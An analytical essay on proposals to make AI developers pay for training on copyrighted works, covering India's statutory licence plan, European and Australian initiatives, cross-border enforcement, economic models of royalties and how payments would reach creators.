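India has the most detailed government plan for making AI developers pay to train on copyrighted works. It would remove owners' right to refuse and charge developers a percentage of their revenue. More than a dozen European governments also want the law to require payment, but they have not settled whether owners would keep the right to refuse. Both plans have to deal with developers who train their models abroad.

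### India's mandatory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) appointed a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. DPIIT published the committee's plan that December in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), under the slogan "One Nation One License One Payment".

Most technology companies asked the committee for an exception that would let them train without paying, while the content industry unanimously asked for voluntary licences. The committee rejected both because it thought an exception would leave creators powerless to seek payment, and that voluntary licensing was impractical when the internet may hold works by a billion owners. It also considered an extended collective licence, but feared that collecting societies would hold out for excessive prices. Many Indian creators also have no society to join, because the four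 registered ones cover sound recordings, films, songs and scripts, but not newspapers or photographs.

The committee recommended a statutory licence to train on every copyrighted work that a developer has lawfully accessed. A developer would still have to buy a subscription before copying articles behind a paywall, and it could not break digital locks. Once it had lawful access, the copyright owner could not refuse to let it train on the work.

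Under India's proposal, developers would pay nothing while training a model. Once the model went on sale, its developer would owe a percentage of the model's gross worldwide revenue each year. The government would appoint a committee of officials, outside experts, one representative of copyright owners and one of developers to set the percentage and review it every three years. Either side could challenge the rate in court. India's electronics ministry supported the plan but wanted to exempt developers below a minimum revenue. The copyright committee refused, because a start-up with little revenue would owe little anyway.

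A new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the royalties. Each developer would tell CRCAT which categories of work it had used and where the works came from, without listing them individually. CRCAT would divide the royalties among the categories and pass each share to one organisation per category, which would pay the owners. Owners who had not registered their works would get nothing. If a category had no organisation, CRCAT would hold its share for three years and then move it to a welfare fund for creators in that field.

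The royalty would also apply to models that developers already sell. The committee calls this a corrective measure, not a punishment, and argues that new developers would otherwise be at a disadvantage. It is unclear whether developers would owe a share of these models' past revenue or only of their future revenue. Paying the royalty would not excuse earlier piracy, because the committee left past conduct to the courts under existing law.

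### One per cent of worldwide revenue

The committee did not propose a rate. At an illustrative 1% of worldwide revenue, a developer that earns $10 billion a year, $200 million of it in India, would owe $100 million, or half its Indian revenue. If the 1% applied only to Indian revenue, the developer would owe $2 million.

At that price the developer might leave India, if leaving would end the obligation. It would lose money by staying unless serving Indian customers cost less than half of its Indian revenue. Royalties on worldwide revenue would also accumulate if other governments adopted them. Twenty countries charging 1% each would take 20% of the developer's revenue, because they would all be charging for the same sales. If each country charged 1% of national revenue instead, the total would be at most 1% of worldwide revenue.

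The committee suggested reducing the royalty in proportion to the share of the developer's training data that is proprietary. The rate-setters would have to define "proprietary" carefully. Otherwise a company could halve its royalty by doubling its training collection with text generated by its own models, while copying just as many books.

If 80% of the developer's training data was text, $80 million of the $100 million would go to the organisation for literary works. With four million registered works and equal shares, each work would earn $20. DPIIT describes an alternative that ranks works by measures such as web traffic, past licences and awards, then gives 60% of the money to a high-value group, 30% to a middle group and 10% to the rest. If the high-value group held 5% of the works and the middle group 20%, each work would earn $240 in the high-value group, $30 in the middle group and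 about $2.70 in the rest.

Neither method measures what a work contributed to the model, and the committee accepts that nobody can measure it reliably. Under equal shares, a short news item would also earn as much as a novel, so owners would have a reason to register as many small pieces as possible. The committee expects fake and duplicate claims and recommends watermarks and fingerprinting to catch them. Those tools can detect copies, but they may well miss new articles generated with a chatbot to collect royalties.

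### Objections in India

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception covering commercial training, with a machine-readable opt-out for open web pages. Under its proposal, owners of restricted material could forbid training by contract. Sharma (2025), in *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan*, reported that Nasscom and several large technology companies considered the licence difficult, if not impossible, to implement. CCIA (2026) also urged India to keep its copyright law flexible and avoid overly prescriptive licensing mandates.

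The rest of the committee answered that small creators may not know how to opt out and cannot check whether developers comply. This is a good argument against relying on opt-outs alone, but it doesn't justify denying them to owners who know how to use them, since a law could pay everyone who stays in and let the others leave. The committee's better argument against opt-outs is that many owners might leave at once, which could make models less accurate and more biased.

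Nasscom also called compulsory royalties a "tax on innovation". The royalty resembles a tax in one respect, because a developer that copied ten thousand books would owe the same percentage as one that copied ten million. But the developer would get legal permission in return, as a radio station does when it pays a percentage of revenue for a blanket music licence. Whether the royalty discourages innovation depends mostly on the rate and on whether it applies to worldwide revenue.

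Publishers and film companies object to losing the right to refuse a licence. The committee consulted the Federation of Indian Publishers, the Producers Guild of India and the Motion Pictures Association, among others. The Indian Music Industry, a record companies' group, told the committee that existing law already allows licensing markets to develop. A broadcasters' group wanted developers to get explicit consent, agree a price and give credit. After the plan came out, Storyboard18, an Indian media trade site, reported warnings that it would distort the market and force copyright owners to take part.

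These groups mostly represent owners with valuable catalogues, who have the most to lose from an official price. Film studios would keep more control than they might fear, because films are usually distributed with digital locks that the licence would not let developers break. Printed books have no such locks, so a developer could buy one copy, scan it and train on it, and the publisher would have to accept its share of the pool.

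If an owner sued for unpaid royalties and the developer denied using other people's works, the developer would have to prove its denial. A large technology company told The Hindu that this reverses the normal burden of proof. The reversal seems reasonable, because only the developer knows what it copied, and the owner would still have to present a plausible case first. But a developer could hardly prove its denial without opening its training data to inspection, and the committee wanted to require little disclosure.

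Obhan, in *India AI copyright paper*, asks why giving private companies access to training data should count as a public interest. The committee answers that fuller data makes models fairer and more accurate for everyone who uses them. That supports a compulsory licence only if voluntary deals would leave serious gaps. *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), from the European digital policy think tank Open Future, called the plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government, but criticised it for paying only copyright owners. Open Future wanted to support the wider set of institutions that make knowledge available.

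The plan has since lost momentum. The committee had promised a second paper, on the ownership of AI output and liability for it, by February 2026, but had not prepared it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The delay need not hold up the training licence, which the first paper covers. The Delhi High Court's provisional ruling for OpenAI in July, which ANI is appealing, may be a bigger obstacle. When the committee proposed the licence, it offered developers protection from lawsuits. If the ruling stands, developers could train without paying, and the licence would make them pay for permission they no longer need.

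### What Europe's institutions want

Only the European Commission can normally propose EU legislation, so the European Parliament and national governments have to ask it to act. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, drafted its *REPORT on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). On 10 March, Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject with 460 votes in favour.

Parliament wants fair payment for the use of copyrighted material and asked the Commission to examine payment for past use. It also wants EU copyright law to cover every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. But it rejected a global licence that would let developers train in exchange for a flat-rate payment, according to *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* (2026) from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. In January, its legal affairs committee also called for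 news publishers to have full control over AI training on their work, including a right to refuse, according to AFP's *EU lawmakers want AI to pay for using copyrighted work* (2026). Parliament has therefore supported compulsory payment but not a licence like India's.

An earlier study for Parliament went further and included a draft article, which DPIIT reproduces. The article would permit training on lawfully accessible works and give owners a right to payment that they could not waive. Collecting societies would exercise the right, and the amount would depend on the scale of use, the kind of works and the commercial value of the model.

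National governments have also pressed the Commission. In May, eight asked it to assess whether copyright law still suits AI, in a note published by the Council of the EU as *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026). On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven wanted new rules. Three days later, fifteen governments, including Germany, France, Poland and Spain, asked for a legislative proposal as soon as possible, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026).

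On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries, led by Germany, had called for EU copyright rules to be revised to require AI companies to pay creators. The countries asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026).

Copyright owners who don't opt out of the EU's text-and-data-mining exception currently get nothing. A right to remuneration could require developers to pay these owners while still letting others opt out, which is closer to what Parliament asked for. If the EU also abolished the opt-out, developers would gain access to more works in return for paying, which is closer to a statutory licence.

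The European Commission has not chosen between the two forms of remuneration right. In *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, it asked for views on how technology affects copyright and on possible future measures. Its stated aim is to improve creators' pay "while making it easier for providers of generative AI to access copyright-protected content". The second form fits that aim better.

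### The proposals from Mistral and Open Future

Mistral, a French AI developer, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Mistral could benefit from the levy even though it would have to pay it. A developer that trains in Europe has to respect opt-outs that an American rival training at home can try to ignore. A levy on every developer that sells in Europe would apply to both, and it could also protect Mistral from lawsuits if it came with permission to train.

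Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) developed the idea into a more detailed mechanism in November, in response to the Commission's consultation. Open Future consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, among others, but takes sole responsibility for the proposal.

The mechanism would apply to any company that commercially supplied access, within the EU, to an AI model trained on publicly available content, regardless of where the company was based or had trained the model. The company would pay a single European fund a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying that access. At a rate of 1%, a developer with $10 billion of worldwide revenue, including $2 billion from selling model access in the EU, would owe $20 million under this mechanism and $100 million under India's formula.

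In exchange, owners could no longer opt publicly available content out of training. They could still keep developers out by putting works behind a paywall or other access control, and license those works separately. The mechanism would not affect retrieval, so a newspaper could still charge for the use of today's articles in answers. Researchers and developers who release open-source models would owe nothing unless someone supplied the model commercially.

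Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, who could not sign away their claim to payment. A significant fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media, because they maintain much of the material that developers use.

| | India's committee | Open Future |
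|---|---|---|
| Works covered | Everything the developer has lawfully accessed | Publicly available content |
| How an owner can refuse | Only by keeping the developer from gaining lawful access | By putting the work behind a paywall or other access control |
| What the royalty applies to | Worldwide revenue from the model | EU revenue from supplying access to the model |
| Who receives the money | Owners who register | Rightsholders, authors and performers, plus libraries and similar institutions |

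Open Future leaves several questions unanswered, including how large the shares should be, how to treat open models and how to count "deemed model access". The last question seems to arise when a company builds a model into another product without charging for it separately. If Google puts AI summaries in a free search engine, no customer pays for the model, so the law would have to assign some revenue to the model.

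The mechanism could also lead more websites to adopt paywalls. A free news site that has opted out of training would have to restrict access or accept the official payment. It might lose readers either way, and restricting access would keep out people as well as crawlers. Parliament's objection to a global licence probably applies here too, although Open Future proposes a percentage of revenue instead of a fixed fee.

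### Australia's collective licence

The Australian government ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception in October 2025, a few months after the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had raised the idea. The Attorney-General's Department has since worked with a group from the technology and creative industries on paid collective licensing, either statutory or extended.

Australia already has much of what a statutory licence for AI training would need. Schools and universities may copy books, articles and broadcasts without asking each copyright owner, as long as they pay collecting societies. If the two sides can't agree on the amount, the Copyright Tribunal sets it. The government could have the tribunal set payments for AI training too, but the tribunal would have far less evidence than it does for schools, where it can compare one agreement with another.

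A school in Melbourne makes its copies in Australia, but a developer that trains in Texas does not, so permission under Australian copyright law is of little use to it. The licence would matter mainly to companies that want to train in Australia, as Anthropic does. If the price is high, they can keep training in the United States and sell the finished model to Australians. The Australian proposals made public so far concentrate on who may refuse permission and do not solve this problem.

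### Authors who object to AI training

A royalty doesn't address objections unrelated to money, such as those of a poet who thinks machines should not write poetry, or a religious community that doesn't want a company to use its hymns. It may even make matters worse by paying people for something they consider wrong.

Defenders of compulsory licences can reply that a poet's veto over one work among billions protects very little, because the model will write poems with or without hers. That is true of the model, but the poet may still object to taking part, just as a pacifist may refuse to fight in a war that would be no different without him. The reply also weakens the case for compelling her, because the developer loses nothing by leaving out poems that make no difference.

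Large owners might also opt out to get a better price, which is a harder problem for developers. A law could let an author withdraw her works only from all developers at once, and for a long period. She could then refuse on principle but could not use her refusal to bargain. Under a comparable French rule for books, an author may withdraw a published work if she compensates the publisher, and if she changes her mind she must first offer it to the same publisher on the original terms. A withdrawal from AI training would still apply only to future models, and developers would have to find and remove copies that other people had posted.

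One work can also matter a lot when the training collection is small. India's licence would cover fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on selected material. A company could buy a novelist's twelve books, fine-tune a model on them and sell imitations of her style. Under the committee's rules, the royalty would be divided among everyone who had registered fiction. If every work earned an equal share, the novelist would get twelve shares out of perhaps a million. She could sue over copied sentences but not over imitation of her style. The right to refuse would therefore be valuable to her, and a legislature that removes it for general training should probably keep it for models fine-tuned on a few people's work.

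Nobody knows how many authors would refuse at any price. DPIIT cites a statement with more than 50,000 signatures that calls unlicensed training an unjust threat to creators' livelihoods. Many signatories may object on principle, but the statement's wording concerns lost income and the absence of a licence, and payment could partly address both. Copyright law already overrides authors' wishes through the American compulsory licence for recording songs and a similar one in India, which applies only after five calendar years from the end of the year of the first recording. These licences are a limited precedent for AI training, because the songwriter at least chose to release the song to musicians, while most authors published before anyone had thought of training AI on their work.

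Under Open Future's access rule, authors can refuse to have their work used for AI training only if they give up open publication. That may suit a newspaper with subscribers, but a poet who wants strangers to find her work online would have to give up those readers to keep developers out.

A voluntary system can respect every refusal. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, for example, uses only licensed material. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes its payment arrangement as effectively a levy created by contract. The main weakness, according to the article, is that a contract can't compel the large commercial developers whose revenue would make the system worth running. Requiring consent therefore disadvantages authors who want to be paid.

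### Charging for models trained abroad

Copyright law applies country by country. If a developer copies a German novel onto a computer in Texas, whether the developer needed permission normally depends on American law. The Munich court that ruled against Suno followed this principle when it applied American law to training in the United States. A training licence confined to Germany or India would cover only developers who train there, and would give them a reason to train elsewhere.

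Tying the payment to sales avoids this, because a developer would save nothing by moving its computers. Open Future would charge for supplying a model in the EU, and the University of Southampton's *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* proposes making a compulsory licence a condition of taking part in the UK's AI market. A developer could end the charge by leaving the market, but if it owed 1% of its European revenue, it would give up the other 99%. This is a strong reason to base the charge on local revenue. Under India's formula, a developer with few Indian customers could save money by leaving.

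The legal basis is less certain. A government could argue that the model contains copies of the works, so offering it in Europe means using the works there. The Munich court's ruling on memorised song lyrics supports that argument, but for most works in a training collection, no one can extract a passage from the model. The High Court in London also held that Stability AI's model contained no copies.

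Alternatively, a government could make payment a condition of selling a model, just as it requires products to meet safety standards. The EU's AI Act already requires companies that sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, but a preamble is not binding by itself. Requiring payment would go much further, because the company may have copied the works lawfully under American law. Developers could object that the EU was regulating conduct in the United States. The EU could answer that it has also adopted laws against selling goods made with forced labour or grown on recently deforested land, even if the country of production allows them. But those laws target serious harms, and a court might be less willing to extend the same reasoning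 to copying that another country permits.

Calling the charge a tax would make it easier to justify legally but much harder to pass, because EU tax laws generally need the agreement of all 27 governments. Copyright laws need only Parliament's approval and the support of 15 governments representing 65% of the population. This may be one reason Open Future based its mechanism on copyright and market-access law.

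For copyright payments, international treaties generally require countries to treat foreign authors no worse than their own. In 2020 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland could not exclude American performers from an EU-guaranteed payment for recorded music unless EU legislation allowed the exclusion. An AI royalty would therefore probably send a good deal of money to American authors and publishers. The share for libraries and museums could also face a legal challenge. In 2013 the same court let Austria spend half of a private-copying levy on social and cultural institutions, but only because they were set up to benefit the people entitled to the levy. A library that serves the general public may not meet that test.

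The United States could retaliate even if the charge were legal. American trade officials found France's 2019 digital services tax discriminatory, partly because its revenue thresholds caught mostly American companies. They announced tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, then suspended them. A levy that the French developer Mistral also paid would be easier to defend, though American developers would probably still pay most of it. Paying American authors would also help, because part of the money would return to the United States.

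Such threats can work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. In April 2025, while negotiating with Washington, India abolished a 6% tax on online advertising bought from foreign companies. That tax applied only to advertising bought by businesses in India, so India would find a royalty on American developers' worldwide revenue much harder to defend.

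## Who would pay and who would be paid

An AI company that owes a royalty can recover some of it by charging its customers more, and a publisher or record label that collects a royalty may pass little of it on to the people who made the works. Peukert's study for the European Parliament gives the most detailed estimate of who would bear the costs and who would gain. It concludes that a statutory licence would probably be best for society as a whole.

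### Peukert's model

The model separates the stock of works that already exist from the flow of new ones. A royalty can't enlarge the stock, but it can pay for new works, which keep AI from going out of date. The value of AI depends on both, and the model sums it up in one number, A, the most that the keenest user would pay:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of works, and σ is the share of it that companies may train on. The exponent γ is above 1 if losing some works does more than proportional harm, for example because the missing works all cover the same subjects. μ is the flow of new works as a share of the number needed to replace outdated ones, and it can't exceed 1. The exponent m measures how much freshness matters.

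Peukert sets γ at 2.88 and m at 0.5. With a stock of 100, full access and enough new works to replace the outdated ones, A is 100. If owners withdraw 2% of the works, A falls to about 94. If they withdraw none, but new works replace only 78.6% of the outdated ones, A falls to about 89.

AI companies would pay a percentage of their revenue into a pool. After administrative costs, the pool would pay for the works that creators would otherwise stop making. Once new works fully replace outdated ones, a higher royalty would only make AI more expensive. The best rate is therefore roughly the lowest one that keeps AI up to date.

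### How much of a royalty users would pay

The model uses these formulas for the price of AI and the quantity that people buy:

Price = A × (1 − κ) / (1 − κr)

Quantity = (A / B) × κ(1 − r) / (1 − κr)

Here r is the royalty rate, B is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit, and κ measures competition between AI companies from 0 (least) to 1 (most).

Suppose A is 10, B is 1 and κ is 0.8. Without a royalty, the price is 2 and people buy 8 units. A 10% royalty raises the price to 2.17 and cuts purchases to 7.83. Users lose 1.38 from paying more and buying less, and the AI company loses 0.69, so users bear two-thirds of the loss. Creators receive 1.70 before administrative costs. This is less than users and the company lose together, because some people stop buying AI that was worth the old price to them.

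This result depends on an unusual pricing formula. AI companies in the model have no running costs, and in standard economic theory such a company wouldn't raise its price in response to a revenue royalty, because the price that earns the most revenue is still the best one when the company keeps only 90% of that revenue. In a textbook market of four identical companies with no costs, the price would also start at 2, but it would stay there after the royalty, and the companies would pay the whole 1.60.

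Real AI services have running costs because every answer uses computing power. If each unit cost 1 to supply, the same four companies would charge 2.80 without the royalty and 2.89 with it, and users would bear a little under a third of the loss. Users would therefore probably pay part of a royalty on AI revenue, but Peukert's claim that they would pay most of it is less certain than the study suggests.

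The form of the payment also affects what users pay. A charge for each answer raises the cost of supplying it, which gives the company a direct reason to raise its price or limit free use. A single fee for training a model stays the same however many people use the model, so the fee has little immediate effect on the price. It may still make AI more expensive in the long run if it keeps competitors out.

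If Peukert is right about who pays, a European royalty would mostly move money from European users to copyright owners, not from American AI companies to Europe. Politicians who present it as a charge on foreign technology companies would be describing it inaccurately.

### What the simulation found

Peukert put dollar figures on the model using data mostly from the United States. In an online experiment, Brynjolfsson and Collis offered people money to give up AI and estimated that American users gained about $97 billion a year beyond what they paid for it. Peukert combined this estimate with AI revenue of $2.25 billion, administrative costs of 10% and a 21.4% fall in new work, based on uploads to the photo site Unsplash.

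The table gives the simulated results in billions of dollars a year. The split between users and companies under the two exceptions follows from the study's formulas.

| Policy | Users | AI companies | Creators, after costs | Administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | 96.7 | 2.3 | almost 0 | −0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | −3.8 | 84.6 |
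| Exception with no payment | 77.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out | 72.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 73.9 |
| Licensing market that maximises creators' gains | 25.0 | 0.6 | 43.0 | −5.0 | 63.6 |

Under the statutory licence, creators would receive about $2.2 billion but spend nearly all of it on making the extra works, leaving them $3 million. In the licensing market, they would net $32.2 billion. Complete Music Update observed that neither AI companies nor copyright owners were asking for a statutory licence, and these figures help explain the owners' opposition.

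Peukert argues that owners should lose the power to refuse, because an owner who withdraws a work doesn't consider the loss to AI users. The argument is sound if the work makes a noticeable difference to the model, but most individual works don't.

The AI companies' position is harder to explain with the model, in which they would earn more under the statutory licence than under a free exception because newer works would make AI more attractive to customers. Peukert says companies focus on short-term profits. They may also doubt that creators will stop producing, or each may hope that its rivals will pay for the new works.

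### Weaknesses in the numbers

The study's figures imply that the best royalty, which it calls "modest", is about 51% of AI revenue. Administration costs $243 million, or 10% of the royalties, so the royalties must total about $2.43 billion, and the companies keep $2.3 billion. By comparison, GEMA proposed 30% of net income, and streaming services pay roughly 15% of revenue for songs. AI would cost about twice as much as it would with no royalty. The simulation shows little harm to users because it assumes that they pay very little for AI compared with what it is worth to them.

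By the same calculation, the royalty in the licensing market is about 97% of revenue, and AI costs more than twenty times as much as it would with no royalty. Under the study's participation formula, nearly every owner would license at that rate. The licensing market therefore does badly in the simulation because AI becomes very expensive, whereas the study's main argument against such markets is that high clearance costs keep works from being licensed. No known licence has a royalty close to that rate. Peukert counted deals worth at least $300 million in total, about 2% of the $15 billion in worldwide AI revenue that the study's assumptions imply.

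The study also appears to subtract administration costs twice in its totals. In the licensing market, administration costs of $3.8 billion imply royalties of $38 billion. Subtracting those costs and about $2.2 billion for making new works leaves roughly the $32.2 billion that the study reports for creators, yet the study deducts the $3.8 billion again from the total. Correcting this raises the licensing market's total to $88.4 billion and cuts the statutory licence's lead from $14.2 billion to about $10.6 billion, without changing the ranking.

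AI revenue has since outgrown the study's estimate. Peukert started from OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $12 billion, assumed that Americans supplied 15% of it because they were 15% of users, and scaled the result up to include other companies. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $150 billion. On the same 15% assumption, American revenue would be $22.5 billion, ten times the study's figure, and a royalty pool of $2.4 billion would take about 11% of it. This adjustment is rough because users' benefits and companies' costs have also changed.

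A more basic problem is that nobody knows how large the pool should be. The study's $2.2 billion for new works comes from a model rather than a count of works. The study sets the stock of works equal to A, which is about 404, and assumes that 1.5% of it, or about six works, goes out of date each period. Making up the 21.4% shortfall at $1.64 a work costs about $2.10, and the study appears to report a number of this size as billions of dollars. The 1.5% is a monthly rate, although the results are yearly. The $1.64 comes from a study of recorded music and would be a surprisingly low price for making a song.

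Peukert's assumption about freshness is easier to defend. By the study's formulas, the statutory licence beats a free exception unless m is below about 0.05, a tenth of the value Peukert chose. But data go out of date at very different speeds. In one news recommendation system, data on readers' clicks lost half their value in 17 hours, while Peukert estimates that the text used to train language models takes three to five years to lose half its value. AI companies can also get current facts through retrieval, and publishers can charge for that without a training licence.

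The ranking depends more heavily on how creators respond. The photo-site evidence showed that people withheld pictures from one website, not that they took fewer. If unpaid training doesn't reduce new work at all, the simulation puts the free exception about $2.7 billion ahead of the statutory licence, because the royalty raises prices without leading to more new work.

In the model, payments also go only to works that wouldn't otherwise exist. A real collecting society couldn't identify those works, so it would have to pay for others too. If the extra works are 21% of new output and every new work earns the same amount, only about a fifth of the money goes to them. A scheme that also paid for old works, as India's would, would spend an even smaller share of its money on new ones.

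Peukert warns that the simulated numbers "are not policy advice" and provides an online tool for trying other assumptions. Yet the study cites the $14 billion advantage in its conclusions and advises regulators who are in doubt to set the royalty slightly too high, because a small overpayment does little harm while an underpayment leaves AI out of date. That advice is reasonable only if royalties lead to new works. The model gives good reason to think a royalty could be worth its cost under that condition, but it is not a usable guide to the rate.

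### What other economic models recommend

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) assumes that AI developers and copyright owners can't negotiate before training because there are too many works. In Gans's model, AI harms owners when its answers reproduce what they sell.

Suppose a publisher sells a travel guide to 1,000 potential readers, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between zero and $100. The publisher earns the most, $25,000, by charging $50, which half of them pay. A chatbot then gives readers the guide's contents one time in five. They would now pay 80% as much for the guide, so the publisher cuts its price to $40 and earns $20,000.

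With no copyright protection, the publisher expects this loss and spends less on the guide. With full protection and no negotiations, owners withhold their works and AI costs more to train. Gans finds that no protection is better if the works save developers a lot compared with the harm to owners. Under a third rule, which can do better than both, developers train freely and any owner whose losses then exceed a threshold can claim its lost profits. The travel publisher would recover $5,000, and an owner with no losses would not be paid.

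Gans's rule avoids having to set a price for every work, and it directs money to owners whom AI has harmed. But it assumes that everyone can see the harm once the AI is on sale. ANI could not show the Delhi court that it had lost subscribers, and a photographer who has lost $500 can't afford to sue for it. The rule would probably suit large publishers better than individual creators. It is meant for training, and Gans accepts that negotiation may be possible for retrieval, where a developer can identify the works it uses.

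*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes another model, by Yang and Zhang, in which generous fair use can benefit society while training data are plentiful but becomes counterproductive when new human work is scarce. This fits Peukert's emphasis on new works, but it suggests that a government could wait for evidence of scarcity before imposing a royalty. If it waits, creators who have changed careers may not come back.

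*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Peukert about bargaining power. It assumes that one AI company sets the price it offers each creator. Suppose each unit of quality in a creator's work is worth $100 to the company, and the creator supplies one more unit for each $10 increase in the price per unit. A price of $100 would produce 10 units, the best result for society, but the company would gain nothing. The company gains the most, $250, by offering $50 and getting 5 units. Even with full copyright and no negotiating costs, the creator therefore supplies half as much quality as would be best for society.

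The shortfall is smaller for conventional work. When many creators produce similar things, extra effort from each adds little, so the level of effort that would be best for society is lower. In a large market of similar creators, each makes about 79% of that effort. Dai and colleagues call the difference in shortfall between original and conventional work an "originality penalty". They propose an intermediary that would bargain for all creators and pay each according to their contribution, which would reward original work more than equal shares would.

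The remedy requires the intermediary to know what each person contributed, and nobody can measure that for a large AI model. Dai and colleagues describe the remedy as a benchmark, not a finished policy. They also assume that creators have no other income and stop working entirely if AI companies pay nothing, which is far from true of most novelists or newspapers. Several large developers now compete, so a creator underpaid by one may be able to sell to another.

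Peukert disagrees with Dai and colleagues mainly because they make different assumptions about bargaining power. In Peukert's licensing market, owners are strong enough to claim nearly all of AI revenue, while creators in Dai and colleagues' model can only accept or refuse an offer. Existing deals suggest that Dai and colleagues' assumption is more accurate for small owners. News Corp and the major record labels have bargaining power somewhere between the two.

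*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different danger. It models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells people's pictures alongside images from an AI trained on those pictures. Suppose staying on the site costs a photographer $100 a month. If she earns nothing from the AI, the site must price human pictures so that she sells enough to cover her costs. Otherwise she leaves and withdraws her pictures from future training.

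If a law gives a photographer $120 a month from AI sales, the site that sells her pictures no longer needs her to sell anything, so it raises the price of human pictures and sends her customers to the AI. In the economic model, the less popular of two photographers loses all her sales but still supplies training data. Both photographers earn more, and total benefits rise because the AI images suit buyers' tastes better. Buyers are worse off because the site charges them more.

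The AI's price and quality are the same with and without the payment, so the payment alone causes the displacement. But the result applies only where one company sets the prices of both human and AI work and loses access to a creator's work when she leaves. It doesn't apply to OpenAI and novels, because OpenAI doesn't set their prices and may already hold copies. On stock-photo sites, and perhaps on music services that sell both human and AI songs, a royalty could pay artists while ending their direct sales. That would serve a policy meant to support artists' incomes, but not one meant to support their careers.

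### Publishers, labels and the people who made the works

All these models treat whoever gets the money as the creator, but the copyright owner is often a company. In a paper on this difference between creators and owners, published on 16 October 2026, Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam warns that a payment defended in the name of creators' human rights may leave them "with little or nothing" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*).

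Izyumenko argues that two different rights have become confused. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects a person's interests in works "of which [she or] he is the author". A record label that has bought a song's copyright is not the song's author, so giving labels stronger copyright may do nothing for the right that politicians cite when they promise to protect creators. Izyumenko also examines a general levy for culture and a right to payment that authors keep after selling their copyright and, according to Rijo, finds weaknesses in both.

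Streaming gives some reason to expect the same problem with AI. Senftleben and Izyumenko found that companies that hold the rights can control access to films and music, while creators often don't benefit as streaming revenue grows. AI licensing deals have a similar bias. Wolters Kluwer points out that they pay owners who have the power to negotiate.

Employed journalists often have no copyright to sell because their employer owns it, so they gain from an AI deal only if their pay rises. Many freelancers sign contracts that transfer all their rights. European law gives journalists somewhat better prospects. Eleonora Rosati, a law professor at Stockholm University, says in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* that individual journalists would be entitled to part of what press publishers earn. The EU's copyright directive entitles authors to an "appropriate share" of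 revenue from the press publishers' right but sets no figure. Germany requires at least a third. In France, Le Monde agreed to pass on 25% to its journalists, including from its deal with OpenAI.

A lawyer could argue that a licence to train a model falls outside the press publishers' right, so the guaranteed share doesn't apply. German law also entitles authors to a separate payment when a publisher starts using their work in a way that was unknown when they signed the contract, and AI training may qualify. But a freelancer may not want to demand this payment from a newspaper that supplies most of her income.

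Book authors have done better in the few deals with known terms. In 2024 HarperCollins gave authors the option of a three-year AI licence that paid $2,500 a book to the author and the same amount to HarperCollins. In Anthropic's piracy settlement, the default for most trade books is also an equal split between author and publisher, or about $1,500 each before legal fees. The Authors Guild thinks half is far too much for a publisher that only passes on permission to train. The publisher can answer that it edited and promoted the book, though sales have usually paid it for that work.

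Legislators could decide how the money is divided. The legal scholar Christophe Geiger has proposed replacing Europe's opt-out with a compulsory payment for commercial training that would go directly to authors, according to Infojustice. Existing European schemes of this kind sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers.

The amount journalists received would depend heavily on how the money was shared. If AI companies paid $100 million for the use of newspapers and administration took $10 million, journalists would get $45 million under an equal split with publishers, or $30 million if publishers passed on a third. If the publishers' contracts didn't cover this money, journalists might get nothing. Some of the money would also go unclaimed, as some song royalties do.

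A guaranteed share is less secure for future works than for old ones. If a publisher expects a new author to receive $1,000 in AI royalties, it can offer her an advance of $9,000 instead of $10,000. A law that stops her from signing away the royalty doesn't prevent this. An author who sold a book ten years ago has already received her advance, so the new royalty is a gain.

Publishers may use the money they keep to hire reporters or commission books, but they may also use it to pay shareholders or replace reporters with AI. *Remuneration for AI Training A New Source of Income for Journalists?* (2026) argues for payment rules that support quality journalism by humans. One way would be to charge newspapers as well as AI companies when they use AI in place of journalists, and to have a collecting society spend the money on human reporting. This would keep publishers from being compensated for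 a loss they were helping to cause, but it would also tax struggling local papers that use AI to stay open.

### Start-ups and open models

Payment rules also affect which AI companies survive. ICLE's *A Competition Policy Analysis of Copyright Protection in Generative AI* warns that copyright can be a major barrier to entry because training requires so much data. A licence costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue, but a start-up with sales of $10 million could not afford it. Large developers may therefore accept expensive deals that their rivals can't afford, especially if judges come to treat such deals as the normal price of training.

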